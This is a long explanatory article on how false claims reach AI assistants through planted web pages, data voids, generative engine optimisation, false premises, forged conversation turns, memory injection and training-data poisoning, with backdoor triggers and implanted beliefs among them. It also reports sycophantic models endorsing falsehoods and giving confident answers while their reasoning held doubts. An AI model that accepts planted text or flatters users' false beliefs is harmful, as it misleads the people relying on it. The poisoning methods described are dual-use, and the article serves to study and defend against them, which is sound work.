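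They then tried ten more inventions, including a snack shop, a television programme and a bookshop, with three posts for each. Nine of the ten appeared in answers, and 28.8% of 2,100 responses repeated an invented detail. The exception was a scented storage box whose name the assistants apparently misread. DeepSeek didn't cite any of the posts for the ten inventions. In the March survey, it had spread its citations more widely than any other assistant, which might make a post on any one site less likely to reach its answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

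Where the team published made a large difference. For each of five little-known travel destinations, the team put one article on a site that assistants often cite and a matching article on a site that assistants rarely or never cite. In all five cases, the first citation or invented detail to appear in an answer came from the often-cited site. On one of the other sites, it took 20 posts to get any result, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site went uncited for a week.

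Germain also published on his own site, and he needed only a day. Search engines may already have indexed his site well. He also had no competition, whereas at least some pages about the travel destinations already existed. The results of Guerra and colleagues also suggest that indexing matters.

An assistant can keep citing a false page after its publisher deletes it. The team deleted all 27 articles after eleven days of measurements, and Doubao was still citing the deleted articles on the protocol when the experiment ended four days later.

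### Data voids

The tests that worked best planted claims that faced little or no competition from accurate pages. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft coined the term "data void" for this situation in 2018, and he and the researcher danah boyd described how data voids arise. Someone may coin a new term, as with bixonimania. An old term may fall out of use, so new pages no longer mention it. During breaking news, people may search for a place or a name before reporters have written about it.

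Even a very well-known subject can have a data void, because a void depends on the specific question asked. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses feeding misinformation to AI systems. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Few people are written about more than Trump, but hardly anyone had a reason to write that he *hadn't* died of rabies. The invented kettle recall benefits from the same lack of pages denying it.

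Google told Germain that his examples were extremely uncommon searches that don't reflect what users normally experience. But Google also says about 15% of the searches it gets each day are new to it, so rare searches are common when taken together. This figure doesn't measure how common data voids are, since many new searches are just unusual wordings of questions that thousands of pages answer.

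An attacker can prompt people to make the search. The fraudster behind "Ulvexa" only needs the parents who read the forum post to look it up, so how often an average user encounters a data void is a poor measure of the risk to those parents.

Data voids also open by accident. The British shoe and handbag retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026, and the retailer Next absorbed it. The official website disappeared, but customers kept searching for the brand. According to Futurism, fraudsters set up imitation shops, and ChatGPT recommended them when asked for popular Russell & Bromley bags. Researchers disagree about how much data voids explain why assistants repeat Russian propaganda.

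### A sentence on a busy page

Where there is no data void, an attacker can add a falsehood to a page that assistants already use. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), a paper from Cornell Tech, examines this approach. Deep-research agents are assistants that run many searches and then write a long report with references. The agents often came back to the same pages, so all that searching diluted any single page less than one might expect. One agent fetched the same YouTube video for all 11 of its questions comparing two products.

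The researchers thought it unethical to plant text on the live web, so they simulated it. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink, all using the model GPT-4o mini. For each topic they picked a page that the system fetched often and that anyone can add to, typically a Reddit thread. Whenever that page came up in a real search, their software added about 13 words of praise for an invented product or business to the short extract that the search engine returned. When Co-STORM looked for Mexican food in Austin, for instance, it highly recommended a restaurant that doesn't exist, citing the Reddit thread.

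| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered extract reached the system | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invention, if the extract reached the system | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invention, all questions | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The last row is the first row multiplied by the second. Both retrieval and the model's use of the text limited the attack, much as they do in a closed collection. The researchers say that an attacker needn't know the exact questions or the agents' searches, but in their simulation, the model that wrote the planted text saw 80% of each topic's questions, and the researchers chose the pages to alter from searches that the agents had run.

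The results also varied by topic. When the altered extract reached the system, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the model treats an unknown cryptocurrency as less credible. For weight-loss supplements, the altered extract never reached any of the systems, because hardly any user-written pages came up repeatedly in the searches, which health authorities' websites seem to dominate.

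The main experiment assumes that the search engine's extract would include the planted comment, but a real comment near the bottom of a long thread might never appear there. So the researchers also gave the systems whole Reddit threads with about 130 planted words at the end. When a system fetched an altered thread, the invention appeared by name in its report 30% to 53% of the time, although the planted words made up at most 4% of the text it had fetched.

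No one has shown that the same method works on the commercial versions. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov could only see which pages these versions cited. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports, but OpenAI Deep Research cited only three such pages in 176 reports. OpenAI's system may be much harder to reach through Reddit, although it may read pages that it doesn't cite. The simulation also leaves out moderators, who might delete the comment before any search engine indexes it.

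After an early draft of the Cornell Tech paper became public, the moderators of a subreddit (a Reddit forum) on medical supplements reported that companies or others were already trying to influence AI answers through the forum, and they tightened its rules. In June 2026, *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026) reported that peptide sellers had been spamming the biohackers subreddit for the same purpose. The Cornell Tech researchers then ran 460 questions about supplements through Co-STORM, with praise for a non-existent compound added to one page. Co-STORM recommended the compound in 10% of its reports. That rate is low compared with the earlier tests, but the questions concern substances that people swallow or inject.

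### Generative engine optimisation

The peptide sellers were practising a crude form of generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means writing and placing web content so that AI answers mention or favour it. GEO grew out of search engine optimisation, the practice of getting pages to rank higher in search results. According to *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of one GEO network, search spammers typically had to run or break into websites and build links between them, and they still needed people to visit the pages, whereas with GEO a page can influence people who never open it.

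The paper that introduced GEO in 2023 found that quotations, statistics and an authoritative tone could make a source more prominent in AI answers. But *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that general rules transfer poorly from one setting to another and that relevance and the order of the sources often matter more. It also warns that rewriting a page to make it more prominent in answers can make it harder to retrieve. When several competitors optimise at once, their gains can shrink.

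Companies sell GEO anyway. Liu and colleagues surveyed 13 providers and found starting prices from $29 to $2,500 a month in the English-language market and from $280 a year to $1,130 a month in China. Most providers offered to write content and track assistants' answers about a client, and some also offered to spread posts across many platforms. These are the providers' own descriptions, which don't show that the services work.

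To see what a buyer gets, the team posed as researchers who wanted attention for a new publication and paid a Chinese vendor $14 to promote a made-up imaging technique. Within 28 minutes, the vendor had placed 13 posts on five platforms, using accounts that had earlier posted about unrelated businesses. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up details. This was a single purchase on a topic with no competing content, so it can't be used to estimate how often vendors succeed.

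Buying more posts brings more citations, but with diminishing returns. The team published between one and 20 articles about each invention on Sohu, a Chinese news portal. The invention with 20 articles received 128 citations in total, about five times the 24 received by the invention with one. Part of the difference may come from the inventions themselves.

Other methods look more respectable. A company can publish a list of the best firms in its field and put itself at the top. It can also pay a distribution service to place a press release on news sites, where an assistant may treat it like any other article. Germain reported that Google's AI answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey drew on paid material of this kind. AI Overviews also repeated a cannabis gummy company's false claim that its product had no side effects. These answers could influence decisions about surgery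 or drugs.

The trade became a public scandal in China on 15 March 2026, when China Central Television's annual consumer-rights programme showed how it works. Someone in the business made up a smart bracelet, used GEO software to produce promotional articles about it and posted them online. AI assistants then recommended the bracelet to people who asked for one. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, assistants mostly did not recommend the invented keyboard when asked for buying advice. A low average success rate still allows for striking successes, which a television programme has good reason to show.

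### Fake shops

Fraudsters can profit from AI answers without targeting AI. In November 2026 the company Podqi published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity answer when shoppers ask where to buy a brand or what its regional websites are. It covered about 151 brands, from small ones to Birkenstock and Lululemon. Landymore reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. These included sites that impersonated real retailers, used the names of defunct ones or sold imitations.

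Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% presented it without comment and only 9% warned against it. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of such answers. Smaller brands fared worst, and questions about regional websites were especially likely to bring up a risky site. A data void could explain both patterns, because a small brand has fewer genuine pages and may have no regional website.

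The study measures how often shoppers are exposed to these sites but doesn't establish why the sites exist. A fake shop can also reach people through advertisements or ordinary search results, so its owner may not have planned on an assistant's recommendation, though the risk to the shopper is the same either way.

### Where marketing ends and deception begins

Much GEO is ordinary marketing. For example, a kettle maker might put its guarantee terms on a clear page, with the question customers ask as the heading. This makes true information easier to find. The page may also rank higher in an assistant's search because it resembles the question, but it doesn't deceive anyone.

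GEO becomes deception if the claim is false or if the seller hides who is making it. Suppose Velkar's kettle really is the quietest on the market, and Velkar pays for 13 posts saying so under 13 names. The posts are true, but a reader, or an assistant comparing sources, will mistake one opinion for 13 independent ones. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* lists similar standards for honest GEO: verified sources, disclosure and no hidden instructions.

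A list on which a company ranks itself first is harder to judge. Most people who see it on the company's own website will take it as advertising, but an assistant can mislead its users by leaving out the source and stating that the company is the best in its field. Much of the fault then lies with the assistant, which could have written "according to the company itself". But if a seller publishes such a list because assistants leave out the source, I would count that as deception too.

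Dishonest GEO probably appeals most to sellers of poor products. CUHK Business School describes a game-theoretic model by the marketing scholars Liao, Ke and Xu in which a firm sells a product of high or low quality and an AI system recommends products based on whatever content it finds. The maker of a good product can rely on genuine praise, but a poor product earns little, so its maker has to fabricate some. The model is a simplification, since makers of good products also buy publicity and even a good product has no reviews when it is new.

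Outsiders can rarely tell which kind of GEO they are seeing. Liu and colleagues note that an answer usually shows only the cited page's address, which doesn't reveal who paid for the page or who owns the account. Near-identical posts that appear on several platforms within minutes are suspicious, but an honest product launch might produce the same pattern. Platforms therefore have to decide for themselves what to allow, as Google did in its spam rules of May 2026, often without knowing what the publisher intended.

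## False premises in the question, the conversation and stored memory

A user can unknowingly pass a falsehood on to an assistant. When the kettle's owner asks, "Why did Velkar recall the K4?", her question contains a false presupposition, a falsehood that a question takes for granted.

A false presupposition is hard to correct because any direct answer to the question accepts it. If a user asks, "Has Velkar fixed the fault behind the K4 recall?", both "yes" and "no" imply that there was a recall. The assistant has to address the presupposition instead and reply that it can't find any recall of the K4.

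The firm's comment under the video review makes such questions likely, because people who hear about a recall want to know why it happened or how to get a refund.

### Why a model answers within the premise

Most questions rest on true premises, and an assistant that disputed every premise would be tiresome. Developers also train assistants to give answers that people rate as helpful, and an explanation of the recall looks more helpful than an objection to the question. Another cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) suggests that a presupposition shows the model what the user believes, and that the model may then treat agreement as what the user wants.

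Going along with the user is sometimes right. Velkar might have written to its customers yesterday, in which case the kettle's owner would have newer information than a model's months-old training data. Without search, the model can't distinguish such news from a rumour.

### How often models challenge a false premise

Sathyanathan and colleagues collected about 13,000 true and false claims on health, science and general knowledge. They put each claim to AI models in five wordings, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations. For a false claim, they counted a response as accurate only if it disagreed with the claim. Among models that reason step by step before answering, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in tests from December 2025, failing to challenge 26% of the false claims on average across the five wordings. The small open model GPT-OSS 20B did worst, at 42%. With reasoning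 switched off, their failure rates were 31% and 55%.

The reasoning models failed to challenge 37% to 70% of false claims when the prompt used the most insistent wording, which asks the model to write something in support of the claim. Some of these responses may therefore reflect compliance with the writing request more than acceptance of the claim, but someone who reads only the finished article can't tell which.

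The researchers also read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim, along with the reasoning behind them. In 57% of these cases the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 43% it had selected supporting evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. Overall, the models gave fewer neutral answers when they reasoned, so a user may get a confident response from a model whose reasoning contained doubts.

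In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) measured the effect of presupposition more directly. They generated over 60,000 plausible names for things that don't exist, such as the "Octave of Florian" and the "Delta Air train crash", and discarded any name that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then gave models questions that either asked whether a thing existed or assumed that it did. The table shows how often three models gave information about an invented term as if it were real.

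| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 7% | 37% | 7% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 42% | 14% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (low reasoning) | 4% | 55% | 55% | 73% |

When asked whether an invented term existed, Gemini 3.6 Flash nearly always said it didn't, yet it gave meanings for four in ten such terms. It also did slightly worse than its predecessor on every question except the first. Even when a model objects to the premise, the rest of its reply may mislead. Jung and Gonen checked 64 responses in which models had declined to answer and found false statements about related things in 11 of them.

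These models had no web search. Jung and Gonen observed that commercial assistants often avoid the error because their search finds nothing under the invented name. But this only helps when the search returns no results, and a search for bixonimania or the K4 recall would return some.

### The cost of checking every premise

One remedy is to have the assistant list and check what each question presupposes. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several such methods in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*. The methods that caught the most false presuppositions also tended to "correct" the most true ones.

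Wang and colleagues read 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13%. When they weighted their results by this share, simply answering the question scored better overall than any of the methods that check for false presuppositions. The sample is small, though, and people asking about medicine or law may hold more false beliefs than average.

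Their figures for the checking step show why. On one set of questions about facts from Wikidata, a public database, Gemini 3 Flash with web search rejected 93.7% of false presuppositions, but also 23.7% of true ones. If it checked 100 questions with one presupposition each, 13 of them false, it would make about 12 correct objections and 21 mistaken ones, so nearly two in three would be mistaken. On questions about cancer it rejected 69% of the true presuppositions, which would mean about 60 mistaken objections for every 12 correct ones.

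Everyday premises are probably easier to verify than those in the test sets, so a real assistant might do better. But the models tended to reject premises they couldn't confirm, so a developer who doesn't want to annoy most users has a reason to make an assistant more willing to accept them. The kettle firm benefits from that leniency without needing any sophisticated technique.

### One invented detail in a medical case

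Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, wrote 300 short patient cases and had physicians validate them. Each case contained one fabricated laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or medical condition. They gave the cases to six models and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication.

The researchers repeated the test with a warning in the prompt. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, an announcement from Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system where several of them work, describes the warning as a one-line caution that the information provided might be inaccurate. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) later ran a similar test on GPT-5.

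| | Without a warning | With a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Average of six models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o, the best of the six | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5, later test | 65% | 7.67% |

The announcement quotes one of the researchers as saying that the warning cut errors "nearly in half", but errors fell by only a third on average. Setting the models' temperature to zero, which makes them choose the most probable wording every time, produced no significant improvement.

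GPT-5 adopted the invented detail more often than the older GPT-4o, yet it responded far better to the warning. This suggests it could often have recognised the fabrication but didn't look for one unless warned. If so, much of the problem is models' default behaviour, and developers could partly fix it without making the model more knowledgeable.

The low figure for GPT-5 has a weakness, though, because every case contained a fabrication, so a model that doubted everything it read would get a perfect score. A doctor who uses the warning also needs to know how often it makes the model question a real but uncommon test. Wang and colleagues' results with premise-checking are a reason to measure this before relying on the warning.

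### Hospital notes and Reddit posts

Omar's team published a larger study in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. It covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, but the hospital's announcement mentions nine models and more than a million prompts. The team used three kinds of material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians.

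Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) reports that the models accepted false information from about 32% of the material overall, with rates of almost 47% for the discharge notes and 9% for the Reddit posts. In one note, described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a planted recommendation told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. OpenAI's GPT models were the least susceptible, while the worst model accepted 63.6% of the false claims.

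Eyal Klang, one of the study's leaders, concluded that the way a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between notes and posts can't establish that by itself, because the claims differed too. Popular myths on Reddit have usually attracted rebuttals, which may be in a model's training data, but nobody had rebutted a recommendation the researchers had just invented. Recommending cold milk is also much less startling than many health myths. A cleaner test would put the same false claim in both formats.

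Kumar and Chopra (2026) come closer to such a test in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, though with trivia questions instead of medical advice. They asked eight models a question, then asked it again with a note that attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the previously correct answers. The eighth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave no more wrong answers than before. With the five models whose parameters are public, the researchers kept the question and the wrong answer the same and varied only the description of the source. A hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers and a verified source the most. Many models are therefore more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is presented as authoritative, which makes Klang's reading of the hospital notes more plausible.

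The same experiment separates deference to sources from sycophancy. In most of the models, a user who claimed to be an expert and to be "pretty sure" of the wrong answer had less influence than the verified source. The hedge in "pretty sure" may explain part of that gap. But Kumar and Chopra found separate patterns of internal activity for the two kinds of endorsement. When they removed the source pattern from Qwen3.5, its agreement with wrong sources fell by 70 percentage points and its agreement with wrong users by only 17. Removing the user pattern reduced agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Two other models behaved similarly.

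A model trained to correct its users' false claims could therefore still accept false claims in a pasted document. It might correct the kettle's owner if she says she believes there was a recall, but not if she pastes in the firm's fake safety notice.

### Earlier turns that someone else wrote

A model rereads the conversation each time it replies, and it normally has no other record of what it said before. In some applications, the user's software sends this history back to the model with every new message. Anyone who controls that software can change a past turn or add a fake one. Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem of Microsoft described this weakness in 2025, in work on getting models to break their safety rules. They noted that services that store the history on their own servers, such as ChatGPT and Copilot, aren't open to the same method.

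An invented turn can contain a false fact as easily as a forbidden request. If the history shows the assistant confirming the K4 recall two messages ago, the next question about refunds rests on a false premise that the assistant seems to have supplied. To object, the assistant would have to contradict what looks like its own earlier reply as well as the user.

Other people's text also gets into conversations without any tampering. A user may paste in an email thread or continue a chat that a colleague shared. The model then receives the whole chat, including parts the user may not have read.

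*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* reports an experiment that inserted text into simulated conversations between patients and three commercial models. Some insertions were adapted to the patient's situation and promoted substances such as red ginseng or opioids. Others contained fake meta-analyses and treatment guidelines. The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 trials (94%), including 15 of 18 that involved pregnancy. It succeeded every time against two of the models and in 30 of 36 trials against the third. The researchers class all of the insertions as prompt injection, so the success rate doesn't show how often fake evidence would mislead the models without any instructions attached.

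### Memories planted by strangers

A false note in stored memory can affect every later conversation, whereas a false turn affects only one. The attacker first has to get the note stored, and one way is through an agent (an assistant that carries out tasks in several steps) whose memory is shared by many users. Some agents save past requests along with their own reasoning, and consult these records when they get a similar request.

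*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, an attack on agents that store past interactions in memory. The attacker has no direct access to the memory and only sends queries, as any user could. These queries include extra text that leads the agent to write out reasoning that ends in the attacker's conclusion. The attacker then repeats the query with less and less of the extra text, until the agent stores a record that looks like an innocent question and a normal answer. When another user asks something similar, the agent retrieves the record and follows its reasoning.

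In a retailer's support bot with this kind of memory, the false record about the K4 would be in the bot's own words. An employee reviewing it would see the bot reach a wrong conclusion, with little sign that a customer had guided it there. But the MINJA attack depends on users sharing a memory. If the retailer keeps each customer's records separate, as the researchers recommend, one customer can't plant false records in another's memory.

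Personal assistants usually keep each user's memories separate, so an outsider needs the user's unwitting help to plant a false one. In February, Microsoft (2026) described a technique it calls AI recommendation poisoning. A company puts a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. The button is a link that opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

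Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different messages of this kind from 31 companies. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. As far as the researchers could tell, all were real businesses, not hackers or scammers. Some messages asked the assistant to remember whole passages of marketing copy. Free software for adding such buttons was advertised as a way for websites to "build presence in AI memory".

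These are counts of attempts. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked or how many assistants stored the note, and it says the effect varied between assistants and over time. In several cases, its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The report shows that ordinary companies are trying to store notes in the memory of people's assistants, but not that they often succeed.

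The method is awkward to block because the link puts the company's words in the box where the user types, so the assistant receives them as the user's own message. This complicates one of the defences Microsoft lists, which is to separate the user's instructions from outside content. It is also normal for a user to ask an assistant to remember something.

### Why a planted memory looks like the assistant's own judgement

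Suppose the kettle's owner clicked a summary button on a rival manufacturer's blog in March. The button sent her assistant a message she never saw, and the assistant saved a note that the rival is the most reliable authority on kitchen appliances. By June she has forgotten the button. She asks which kettle to buy, and the assistant recommends the rival's, perhaps with plausible reasons.

With a planted web page, the user might at least have had a link to follow. A stored note may not come with one, and even when the assistant links to pages, the note may have influenced which pages it preferred. The user also expects the assistant's advice to reflect what it knows about her, so a preference for one brand can look like good personal advice, especially if it recurs over several months.

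Comparing answers is more useful against a planted memory than against a planted page, because a friend who asks the same question doesn't have the false note and may get a different recommendation. The kettle's owner could make the comparison herself by turning memory off and asking again, but she would need some reason to suspect her assistant. An outside auditor who tests the assistant from a new account will find nothing wrong.

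Microsoft advises users to look through their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The second suggestion is less dependable, since tests by Wan and colleagues suggest that a model can't reliably say why it favours a source. Checking saved memories may also miss a planted note about a "trusted source", because it is phrased like one of the user's own preferences.

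### Endorsements on demand

In all of these cases, the person misled is the one using the assistant. Someone can also mislead other people with an elicited endorsement, which means getting an assistant to agree with a falsehood and then sharing its reply. For example, the kettle firm could ask for a short article on the dangers that led to the K4 recall, then post a genuine screenshot of the reply, with the request left out, as proof that "even ChatGPT confirms it".

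Besides the request, the picture may leave out earlier turns, custom instructions or stored memory that the firm used to set up the answer. The firm can also keep trying until it gets the answer it wants. If an assistant had a 10% chance of accepting a particular false claim on each independent attempt, someone who asked 20 times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one usable answer (1 − 0.9²⁰). They would not post the replies that rejected the claim, so a low error rate in tests offers little protection against people who select their evidence.

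In July 2025, Chinese entertainment media reported that the AI company DeepSeek had apologised to the actor Wang Yibo for spreading a false rumour about him. The company had made no such statement. Fans had pressed its chatbot to write an apology, which then circulated as an official announcement.

People can also fake an assistant's answer without using the assistant. After Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, users posted many real examples of absurd answers, but also fakes. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that month that AI Overviews had never given the answers shown in widely shared screenshots about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression. A company has an interest in disowning embarrassing answers, and outsiders can seldom check its denial, because an assistant may answer the same question differently an hour later.

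ChatGPT, Grok and other assistants let users publish a conversation as a page on the assistant's own website, which proves that the assistant produced the text. Criminals have used such pages to spread malware. In December 2025 the security company Huntress traced an infection with Atomic macOS Stealer, a program that steals passwords and other data from Apple computers, to a search for how to free up disk space on a Mac. Prominent Google results led to shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations that offered friendly, step-by-step help, including a command to paste into the computer's Terminal program. The command installed the malware.

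Victims had few of the usual warning signs. The address belonged to a well-known AI company, the page looked like an ordinary chat, and there was no suspicious file to download. Kaspersky, another security company, described a similar campaign that month, in which a search advertisement led to a shared ChatGPT conversation presented as an installation guide for OpenAI's Atlas browser. According to Kaspersky, the attackers had steered ChatGPT into writing the guide and removed the earlier part of the conversation before sharing it.

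## Falsehoods absorbed in training

The kettle firm's page could affect a model long before anyone asks about the K4. In training, a model adjusts its parameters, or weights, to better predict the training text. The weights don't record where a claim came from, so anything the model learns about the recall this way comes without a link.

Falsehoods also reach assistants much more slowly through training than through search. Germain's hot-dog ranking reached them through search within a day, but a page can't affect a model's weights until a developer has collected it and trained a new model, which usually takes months. Deleting the page after that doesn't change the model. To remove the falsehood, the developer has to train a replacement or try to edit that one fact, which is hard to do cleanly.

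Search can sometimes correct the error, because models tend to follow the text they fetch. If the assistant searches, a safety statement from Velkar may override what the model learned.

### From web page to training text

*TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian firm Tilde prepared the training text for an open model covering 34 European languages. Most of the text came from large public collections of web pages, such as CulturaX and HPLT. A planted page can enter the training text through these collections only if it is online when a crawler (a program that copies web pages) visits and the compilers keep it.

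Tilde then filtered the text, removing blacklisted websites, pornography and addresses with more than four subdomains, which are typically spam. It deleted repeated lines and, in most languages, documents made up mainly of paragraphs already seen elsewhere. It also used statistical checks to remove documents with fewer than 50 words or with too many digits or capital letters. The model then trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

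These checks cover where a text comes from and how it is written, but not whether it is true. The fake recall notice would pass if it were in fluent prose on an unlisted site. Copying it onto a thousand sites would achieve little because a filter removes repeated text, but a thousand differently worded versions might all get through. Tilde also repeated text in smaller languages to make up for its scarcity, so a false page in Latvian that survived the filters would count more than twice.

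### How little false text it takes

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced some of the text in The Pile, a popular public training collection, with medical misinformation. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, which together appear in about 4.5% of The Pile's documents. Replacing just 0.001% of the tokens made the resulting models more likely to repeat medical errors, but they did as well as models trained on the unaltered text on the standard tests for medical AI.

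For a model trained on as much text as Tilde's, 0.001% would be 20 million tokens, or about 12,000 documents of 1,700 tokens each. That would be a lot for a kettle firm to produce, but not for a well-funded campaign that used AI to write them. Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, another public training collection, which is 270 times the share that Alber's team used.

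The team put the misinformation directly into the training set, so the experiment doesn't show how much would survive crawling and filtering. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system where the study's leader works, says an attacker might get misinformation into training data by hiding fake articles in a web page's code, where visitors don't see them, and timing this to coincide with a known crawl. One of the team's examples was a fabricated study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

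As a safeguard, Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between things such as drugs and diseases. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The method's F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of warnings that were correct, was 85.7%. That implies about one in five warnings was a false alarm. The method also needs a reliable database of the subject, and some subjects, such as kettle recalls, don't have one.

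Alber's team varied the share of false text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more of it when the training set is larger, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. They aimed to make the models write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and otherwise behave normally.

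The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. A bigger training set therefore gave no protection against this attack.

But learning a trigger differs from learning a false claim, because the trigger phrase is unlikely to appear elsewhere in the training text, so nothing there contradicts its link to the gibberish. A false claim about the boiling point of water would contradict a huge number of correct statements. Earlier research suggests that which claim a model learns in such cases depends on how often each appears or how trustworthy its sources look. If frequency matters, an attacker would need more false documents for a well-covered subject than for an obscure one. The kettle recall may be closer to the trigger, since hardly any pages contradict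 it, but Souly and colleagues didn't test false claims.

In a 2023 experiment, about 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words or phrases as negative. A marketer could presumably target a competitor's brand name in the same way. The examples were in the data for instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. Outsiders usually have less access to that data than to the web.

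It is also unclear whether the 250 documents would still affect a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues didn't give their models the realistic later training that developers use to make a model helpful and safe. In a related test, where a trigger switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted falsehood

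*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model trained on a falsehood only repeats it or also uses it in other ways. For each of 24 false claims, the researchers further trained Llama 3.3 70B, a finished model, on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The documents included news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and they gave the claim a background and consequences. For comparison, the researchers also tried stating the claim in the model's instructions and editing the model's weights directly.

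One claim was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Without mentioning the false temperature, the researchers asked the model to do three tasks it should affect, which were writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models generally applied their false claims in tasks like these, whether they had been trained on the false documents or given the claims in their instructions. Direct editing worked poorly, so it may also be a poor way for developers to correct a single planted fact.

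Of the two successful methods, training on the documents made the claim harder to dislodge. When someone challenged it, models that had the claim only in their instructions often gave it up, while those trained on the documents mostly kept it. They did so even after a warning that their training had included something false, or after four rounds of debate with another model. Some defended the claim with details from the made-up documents. More reasoning didn't help much either, and one model noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

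The claim's plausibility made a large difference. In a further test, the researchers looked for a pattern in a smaller model's internal activity that would distinguish implanted falsehoods from true statements. The table gives an example and the result for each kind of claim.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Could the test detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | No |
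| Plausible earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the test may have picked up quirks in the wording of the AI-written documents. But the obvious falsehoods were less stable in conversation. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to check a text that stated it.

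The kettle recall would belong with the plausible events, which were the hardest to detect. But the firm couldn't copy this experiment, because Slocum and colleagues controlled the training and used 40,000 documents for each claim. They wanted to know whether developers could use implanted facts to make AI safer. Their results show how firmly training can fix a falsehood in a model, but provide little evidence of how easily an outsider could put one there.

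### State media and the language of the question

Governments can publish far more text than a small company can. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), traces Chinese state media from training text to models' answers.

The researchers first searched CulturaX, one of the collections that Tilde used, for state-media text. By matching runs of five words, they found it in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents. That is 1.64% of the Chinese total, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. The share reached 24% among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. Commercial models had also memorised some of this material. They completed distinctive state-media phrases 3% to 10% of the time when given the first half.

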